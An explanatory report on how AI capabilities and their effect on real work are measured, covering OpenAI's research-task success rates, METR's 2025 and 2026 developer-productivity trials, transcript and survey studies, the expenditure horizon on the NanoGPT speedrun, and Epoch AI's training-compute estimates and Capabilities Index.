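Work from Anthropic's fellowship program points in the same direction. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. The test has 92 pairs, and human researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with those answers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, chance could move the model's score by about ten points in either direction, so it may have done only slightly better than guessing. The humans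 also had an advantage, because the test keeps only pairs on which researchers felt strongly after a chance to discuss their disagreements.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch is one small research organization and was judging by its own standard, but the result is still a useful warning against assuming that the models with the best benchmark scores can do real work as well as an employee.

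The way developers train their models may explain part of the gap. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to recognize success, preferably automatically. Developers can therefore train most easily on the kinds of task that METR can score most easily. A chart made from such tasks could keep rising steeply while models' judgment improves at a different rate. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish. A rating such as "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into hours or used to calculate a doubling time.

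### What developers' own records show

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which reports how often agents complete the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

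These rates are much lower than METR's chart would suggest. If a model has a horizon of 40 hours and the slope from the earlier example, *β* = 0.6, METR's formula predicts that it will complete about 90% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour group. OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low rate for writing code for those systems is striking because METR's chart mostly measures software work.

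Naam makes the most direct comparison so far, using OpenAI's figures and similar ones that Google published with its Gemini Argon model. He puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He estimates that METR's chart would imply horizons 41 times as long for Google's models and 33 times as long for OpenAI's. He complains that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data.

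His figures for METR's side are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. His multiples imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. An error of five points would double or halve either figure, but the OpenAI estimate looks reasonable. METR's 80% horizons have usually been about a fifth of its 50% horizons, so if the work-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, the model's 80% horizon should be around eight hours.

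Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the tools that the agents use. This is fair, because METR tries to remove ambiguous and impossible tasks from its own set. The adjustment also makes a considerable difference at 80%. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short ones. Naam says that the uncertainty in these adjustments doesn't change his overall conclusions much. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two multiples may not be comparable, and Google's might fall if he adjusted it the same way.

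A more serious problem is that the two scales probably count different people's hours. METR counts a newcomer's time. OpenAI estimates the human work required, which for tasks assigned by its own researchers presumably means the time of someone who knows the company's systems. If such an insider is ten times faster than a newcomer, the 33-fold gap falls to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. Naam knows about this difference and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. That's true, but on a logarithmic scale a factor of ten accounts for most of either gap, and messier tasks and a stricter idea of success could easily account for the rest. However, ten is the top of the range he mentions, and if insiders are only three times faster, a gap of about elevenfold would remain at OpenAI.

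Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart. His choice of 80% matters a lot. METR's formula gives a rough curve from the two rows of OpenAI's table if 2.8 and 5.7 hours represent the two groups of tasks. Without adjustments for bad tasks, the 80% horizon then rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The match with Naam's adjusted figure is probably a coincidence. But the 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, or 2.6-fold in seven months. A doubling time of 3.6 months would give a 3.8-fold rise over the same period. So the horizon for real work at OpenAI seems to be shorter than the chart's and to grow more slowly, but at 50% success the growth is not dramatically slower.

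Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and both 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the table. The figures are also sensitive to impossible tasks; if one in ten of October's tasks was impossible, the same calculation gives an 80% horizon of 26 minutes for that month instead of 16.

Trends in OpenAI's data are also hard to interpret because its researchers decide what to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in those decisions. Researchers who learn what agents do well will give them more of that work, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. They may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, in which case the rate understates the progress. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem, but only because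 METR removed them from the setting in which people choose what to delegate, which also makes them unlike real work.

A low rate of unaided success doesn't make the agents useless, either. OpenAI asked 28 of its researchers whether they would rather have its latest internal model, or a mid-career human engineer together with a model from 2024. All but one chose the latest model. They work for the company that makes the model, the question was hypothetical, and they weren't paying for it. But an agent that fails at half of its three-hour tasks can still be worth having if its failures are easy to spot. TechRadar reports that they often aren't, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

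## What did METR's trials of developer productivity find?

People can like working with an AI tool and still misjudge how much time it saves them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did. METR began a second trial in August 2025, but too many people avoided working without AI for METR to trust the results. It has since tried other ways to measure uplift, the change in people's speed or output caused by using AI.

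### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on their projects for five years. Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

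Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split larger jobs into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. If AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool they liked, or none. Otherwise, they could use a search engine but not generative AI.

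METR gave Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to developers who didn't already have it and taught them the basics. The developers in the trial mostly used it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models when the trial began in February 2025.

Some earlier experiments counted lines of code or the number of changes people submitted. AI can raise both without more work getting done, since it may write longer code that does the same thing. METR avoided this problem by having the programmers choose their tasks before the coin flip and then measuring the time spent on them. The programmers reported this time themselves, including any changes they made after a colleague had reviewed the code, and they usually recorded their screens. The projects had strict reviewers, so it would have been hard to save time by submitting poor work.

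The programmers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. On a simple comparison of averages, the tasks with AI took 34% longer. But chance had assigned slightly harder tasks to the AI group. The programmers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. METR corrected for this difference with a regression, which estimates the effect of AI while holding the forecast constant:

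log *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log *F* + *ε*

*T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the programmer could use AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the forecast of the time without AI. The constant *α* sets the general level, *δ* measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and *ε* is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, *β* corresponds to a percentage change of exp(*β*) − 1. METR's result gives a *β* of about 0.174, or 19% more time, so a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it.

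| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in time, so it only just excludes zero. The interval was somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues used a method that also accounts for chance in which programmers took part. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a large time saving in this setting than for a slowdown of any particular size.

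The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of where AI would help most, since it didn't slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they misjudged its average effect by about 40 percentage points, and finishing the tasks barely changed their minds. Nate Rush, who led the trial with Joel Becker, said in IBM Think's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study didn't fully explain this gap.

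### Why AI might have slowed them down

The programmers were free to ignore the AI, so they would presumably have stopped using it if they had noticed that it was slowing them down. Overconfidence in AI is therefore one of the five explanations that METR considers likely, out of 21 examined. METR found evidence against six others and couldn't reach a conclusion on the remaining ten. With only 16 programmers, it had too little data to test each explanation reliably, and it presents the whole analysis as speculative.

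Three of the other likely explanations for the slowdown are that the programmers knew these projects well, that the projects were large and complicated, and that much of the necessary knowledge had not been written down. AI slowed people more on kinds of tasks they had done before. One programmer, who was using a feature called Git hooks for the first time, thought the work would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said an agent could not possibly do better than him on a specialized part of the code that he maintained. A third knew that a strange-looking line had to stay because older versions depended on it, but found this sort of thing very hard to convey to a model.

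The last likely explanation is that the AI was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes it generated in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to clean up its code. METR's staff labeled what the programmers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them.

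METR could rule out several less interesting explanations for the slowdown. The programmers mostly used up-to-date models. Those who worked in similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause. Programmers used AI when they weren't supposed to in only three of the 54 recordings METR checked. Replacing the times they reported with the length of their recordings made almost no difference to the result.

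The objection that the programmers lacked practice is harder to dismiss, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had used it lost about as much time as those who hadn't, and nobody seemed to improve much over the first 30 to 50 hours. The one programmer whom METR had recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience was about 25% faster with AI, which might suggest that long practice helps. But after METR put the paper online, a second programmer said they had made a mistake and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that person down. Combining the two brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

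Some developers may also have been willing to work more slowly if the work felt easier. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and one said that working with AI felt like less effort.

METR doesn't claim that the result applies to most programmers or to other professions. It says the findings are consistent with AI saving a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that better models or better ways of using them could reverse the result even for the programmers it studied. Its early tests suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working as an agent, could often get the core of such tasks right while leaving out documentation or tests that the projects required.

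### The follow-up that METR couldn't trust

METR (2026) ran a second trial to test whether newer tools had changed the result. It recruited 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. Together, the two groups contributed more than 800 tasks. As before, the programmers chose their tasks and METR assigned the tasks to conditions at random, but it paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

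| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Follow-up, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the follow-up's intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't show that AI saved any time. METR still thinks that it probably did, and that the true savings were larger than its estimates. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become popular during 2025, and a growing share of programmers didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR they were keeping some tasks out of the trial for this reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand, because the coin flip might mean doing them without AI.

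This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by systematic differences between the people or tasks in a study and those that stay out. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 60 minutes without AI. With AI, eight take 57 minutes each and the other two take 15 minutes each.

- If all ten tasks enter the trial, the total falls from 600 minutes to 486, a saving of 19%.
- If the programmer leaves out the two tasks that gain most, the total falls from 480 minutes to 456, a saving of only 5%.

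Random assignment doesn't correct this bias, because it applies only to the tasks that people submit. The estimate is fair for the eight ordinary tasks but leaves out the other two. It also falls if the programmers who gain most from AI refuse to take part.

METR also found problems with the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran an agent on one task while working on another found it difficult to say how long either had taken. Others produced work of a different quality with AI, for instance with more documentation or tests, so their times with and without AI don't measure quite the same work.

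METR attributes the selection mainly to programmers' rising expectations of AI, but says the pay cut probably contributed. Because the tools improved and the pay fell between the two trials, METR can't tell how much each mattered. Keeping the old rate would have made the trials easier to compare.

For the same reasons, the change from 19% more time to 18% less is not a reliable measure of progress. The returning programmers were the ones still willing to work without AI on half of their tasks. One participant in the first trial had already said they probably wouldn't join another because of that condition. Largely because of what participants told it, METR believes that AI was saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It has published the data from both trials so that outsiders can analyze them.

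Some posts nevertheless presented the follow-up as showing an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR had not claimed this. The 18% comes from ten people, METR's estimate for the other 47 was 4%, and METR considered the data too unreliable to give the size of the effect. The 18% is also a reduction in time per task, which would mean finishing about 22% more tasks per hour. It would be equally wrong to say that METR found AI useless in the second trial, because METR thinks the missing tasks and people made the benefit look smaller than it was.

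METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, so Bowley's explanation that programmers won't work without AI any more goes too far. But he is right that each trial gives a narrow view of how companies produce software, because open-source contributors mostly work alone on one task at a time. He cites a CircleCI report that found teams were writing code faster while less of it reached production.

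METR described several ways to redesign the experiment. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and perhaps pay more, so that people would be more willing to accept the rules. It could also give everyone the same tasks, so that they couldn't hold back the ones where AI helps most. But choosing the tasks for people would lose much of the realism that distinguished the 2025 trial. Becker and colleagues had criticized an earlier experiment, which found that AI made people 56% faster, because it asked them to build a very basic web server, a task unlike most programming work and probably similar to much of what the model had seen in training.

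METR could instead assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Programmers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer would agree to take part. The result would also be less precise for the same number of participants, because programmers differ so much from one another.

### Transcripts and surveys

Records of work that people have already done with AI are much easier to collect than trial data, and nobody has to work without AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR compared these estimates with the time the staff spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. By this measure,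 the staff would have needed about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI.

These ratios probably exaggerate the benefit. The transcripts contain only tasks for which somebody chose to use AI, whereas the second trial was missing some of the tasks where AI helps most. A researcher who spends four hours on work that AI makes four times as fast and another four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done overall, because the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI. Some of the work also wouldn't have been worth doing by hand. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one employee, tasks that the employee would otherwise have skipped made up about 47% of the estimated time. The AI model's time estimates also tended to be too long, though they were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates that METR had for comparison. METR therefore treats the results as a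 soft upper limit on the real gain.

The transcripts suggested that the trials could have missed gains from running several agents in parallel. The employee with the highest ratio had more than two main agents running at once on average, while the others usually had only one. The 2025 trial randomized individual tasks, mostly small ones, and METR now thinks this design may understate those gains. However, the extra agents may have mainly been doing less valuable work, and a ratio of times doesn't measure the value of work.

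METR (2026) asked the 349 technical workers in its survey several versions of a question about how much AI increased the value of their work. One was how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as what they had delivered in the past month. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times for value, compared with three times for speed. METR had expected a difference because people use AI for things like a nice interactive dashboard, which would have taken a long time to build by hand but doesn't matter much to the project.

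The same respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way and AI was slowing its participants down. Both could be true, because the survey and the trial covered different workers and value isn't the same as time. But the first trial is the only study METR knows of that compared people's beliefs about AI's effect on their work with the measured effect, and it gives little reason to trust the respondents' estimates. METR's own staff, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

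METR also examined seven people who claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could find public results of the work for only two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. A survey can still show how opinions change over time, or be run inside an AI company that would never let half its researchers work without AI. METR recommends asking about value, and prioritizing answers from managers or productivity researchers over those from the people doing the work.

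Counting output raises a similar difficulty, since an eightfold increase in code could mean a much smaller increase in useful research. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents had, at a minimum, more than doubled what each researcher achieved.

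### What an agent can do with a budget

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent working alone achieves the same improvement as people would for the same money. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how much AI helps them. METR's earlier tests suggest that agents do well with small budgets because they quickly find the easy improvements, but then run out of ideas while people keep making progress.

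METR estimated the human work behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest was convenient because METR (2026) had already studied it as a form of AI research with a long record of human effort. Two of the most prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements, which together increased the speed by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the work behind all the other improvements. METR settled on about 16 hours for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

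Six models then started from the contest's March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own operation and on computing for experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 did best, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300 and a final improvement of about 1.5%. At METR's rate for human work, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%.

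The contest's maintainer said he would accept roughly 70% of the ideas from the two best models, though he called most of the changes "fiddling with knobs". He also rejected a few tricks that worked only because the model had tuned them to the contest's exact target. METR concluded that agents working alone had so far made little difference to progress on NanoGPT. It values the human effort on NanoGPT since 2024 at about $250,000.

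The dollar figures depend heavily on how much METR assumes that people cost:

| Cost of a 1% improvement by people | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR calls its $2,500 figure highly uncertain and says it probably underestimates the human effort, because it leaves out much of the time people spent reading, thinking and discussing ideas. A higher human cost would make the agents look better. The agents might also do better with more efficient software, since experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. The Decoder pointed out that the results don't cover later models, such as Opus 5, which might do better. The measure will stop working if agents become cheaper than people at every budget, because there will be no point at which the two are equal.

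The expenditure horizon covers only agents working alone, while the programmers in METR's trials used AI as an assistant. A person who knows when to rely on the agent and when to take over might achieve more than either could separately, although the 2025 trial shows that the combination can also do worse than the person alone. METR says the ideal way to find out would be an experiment comparing people with and without AI, but its research notes up to 16 November 2026 don't include a new one.

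## How does Epoch AI estimate trends in AI?

Epoch AI gets most of its figures from material that anyone could collect, whereas METR's trials depend on programmers who agree to follow the rules. Epoch AI uses sources such as technical papers, benchmark scores, chip specifications and satellite images to estimate how much computation developers use to train their models. It also estimates how the abilities of models from different years compare, even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

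### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. Some developers publish it. For the rest, Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out two main methods. Epoch prefers to count the operations if it knows the size of the model and the amount of training data. For a typical language model, the formula is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) the model trains on, including repeats. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter, for a total of about six.

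The data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* include an estimate of the compute used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, so its training took about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, Epoch counts only the active ones.

The other method starts from the hardware:

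*C* = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. OpenAI disclosed that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. Epoch assumed 30% utilization and a number format in which the V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds a day, 125 trillion operations a second and 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

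Epoch AI had to estimate GPT-4's hardware and training time from secondhand reports alone. It puts the model's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For illustration, 25,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second, would give about this total if they ran for 90 days at 35% utilization. Changing these numbers shows how sensitive such an estimate is to its inputs.

| Change to the inputs | Training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
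|---|---|
| None | 2.1 |
| Utilization of 30% | 1.8 |
| Utilization of 50% | 3.0 |
| 60 days of training | 1.4 |
| 120 days of training | 2.8 |
| Chips, days and utilization all 25% lower | 0.9 |
| Chips, days and utilization all 25% higher | 4.1 |

Because the method multiplies its inputs, modest errors in the same direction compound quickly. These errors can also matter legally, since the EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the figure in the second-to-last row would put GPT-4 just below it.

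Epoch grades its estimates of training compute by how far off they might be. Its 90% interval extends a factor of three either way for "confident" estimates, ten for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. Its documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, which implies a 90% interval from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch expresses more confidence in the GPT-4 estimate in its list of the largest models, where it labels the estimate "low-precision" and uses "speculative" for others.

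Estimates this rough can still reveal a trend if there are enough of them. Epoch's training compute estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 22 times its estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Based on these two models alone, training compute appears to grow about fivefold a year. If the GPT-4 estimate were wrong by a factor of three, growth could be as low as about threefold or as high as about ninefold a year. With many models, the individual errors partly cancel out, unless they are all too high or all too low. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval from 2.0 to 2.9.

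### When a developer discloses nothing

If Epoch doesn't know a model's training data or hardware, it can estimate training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate.

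Epoch AI tested this method on models whose training compute it already knew, estimating their compute from their scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. Epoch can't run this test on models from secretive developers, which are the models it most needs the method for. If those developers train more efficiently, their models will reach a given score with less compute, and Epoch's estimates will be too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by using only relatively efficient models for comparison.

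Epoch AI can also estimate training compute from clues such as cost. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI inferred that training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used ranges instead of single figures for models whose compute was undisclosed. Its range for GPT-4o was 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its range for the video model Sora Turbo spanned a factor of 100.

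The benchmark method doesn't work for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They use extra computation while answering, so a high score no longer implies as much training. Around mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that it believed were trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but included them because they performed well and their developers had enough chips. Another 22 models might be over the threshold. Epoch's compute data is therefore weakest for some of the most capable models.

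### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and then can't be used to distinguish between the strongest models. A benchmark that is too hard can't be used to compare weak models either. For example, GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score zero on FrontierMath.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to put all models and benchmarks on one scale. They used the same kind of curve as METR:

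*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *p* is the expected score, *C* is now the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. METR bases difficulty on how long tasks take people, but Ho and colleagues estimated difficulty, slope and capability together from the scores alone, without using release dates or training compute.

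The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI distinguishes better between models close to its difficulty, but WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

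Models that have taken more than one benchmark make it possible to link those benchmarks. Suppose an old benchmark and a new one both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. By the formula, the model is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 20 points below the new one's, so the benchmarks are 40 points apart. A second model that scores 50% on the new benchmark must be 20 points better than the first, even though it has not taken the old one. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

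In October 2025, Epoch launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which applies this method to continually updated data. The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, because scores near the extremes provide little information about its ability. The current version gives a 90% interval for each model. Since Epoch estimates everything jointly, a model's index can change when Epoch adds other models' results.

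### What a point means

A single ECI value has no meaning on its own, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so 20 points is the difference between a leading model of June 2024 and one of August 2025.

On a particular benchmark, each additional point multiplies the expected ratio of right to wrong answers by exp(*α*), which is about 1.23 for ARC-AGI and 1.08 for WeirdML. Naam equates five points with one doubling of METR's time horizon, which roughly matches what Epoch observed when it launched the index. Ho and colleagues' capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%.

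Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and suggests that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But these intervals are equal only because the formula makes them so. A different curve could stretch one part of the scale relative to another, and steady progress might then look faster or slower.

A single score also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking, and they think theirs probably favored subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even with the same questions.

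Developers can also inflate the index by training for particular benchmarks or by publishing only their best scores. To limit selective reporting, Epoch runs some benchmarks itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards, but this doesn't correct for training aimed at a benchmark.

With capabilities on one scale, Ho and colleagues could also estimate how much training methods were improving. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to measure how much compute alone helps, since models within a family shared a training method but differed in training compute. They attributed the rest of the progress to better methods and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year. It is plausible that methods were improving, but the rate is little more than a guess, because the estimate was about fourfold with the Llama 2 family and 20-fold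 with Llama 3.1, and the overall range was from no improvement to 50-fold.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch's best-known finding from the index is that progress accelerated around April 2024. Epoch took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The lines fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, an increase of about 85%, which Epoch rounds up to 90% in its summary.

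Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch compared them using the AIC and BIC. These statistics reward a close fit but penalize extra parameters, and lower values are better.

| | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times. Two lines fit better than one by AIC in 90% of these samples and by BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. This is fairly good evidence that a single straight line is wrong, but 17 models are too few to establish the size or date of the change precisely.

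Ho and colleagues had found a similar speed-up of 1.95 times, also in April 2024, which narrowly missed their twofold threshold for declaring an acceleration. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommended using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve, including a single straight line, smooth exponential growth, and a hyperbola that rises to infinity at a definite date. Epoch fitted each curve to early data, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test. It ran the test on the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, in which models have five attempts to write working code without outside tools.

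Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fit the first three measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several smooth accelerating curves fit almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the exact pattern. A single straight line fit WeirdML best, although only about a year of its data came from before reasoning models. Epoch suspects that developers haven't trained their models for WeirdML's restrictive conditions as they have for other programming and mathematics tasks. The speed-up may therefore apply mainly to work that a computer can check automatically, which would be a much narrower finding than a general acceleration of AI. METR's time horizon and the ECI both emphasize such work, so finding a speed-up on both doesn't rule this out.

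Reasoning models seem to have arrived too late to explain a change in April 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, argues that METR's faster trend began in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, that September. It adds that several non-reasoning models lie on the faster trend.

The fitting method may account for some of this discrepancy. A fit made of two connected lines can't jump, so if reasoning models brought a sudden gain in September 2024, the fitted line has to start rising more steeply before then. In data that Epoch AI collected in September 2026, the line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with six for other models, and starts almost five points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, before there were any reasoning models. A bend in early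 2024 is therefore compatible with a jump in September. But developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer around the same time, so the trend can't show which change was responsible.

### Data centers, chips, prices and open models

To study data centers, Epoch combines satellite images and permits with its estimates of training compute. In December 2025, Epoch's Jaeho Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site could do more than 20 of these runs every month. He expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. These figures depend on Epoch's uncertain estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and would halve if GPT-4 took twice as much compute as Epoch thinks.

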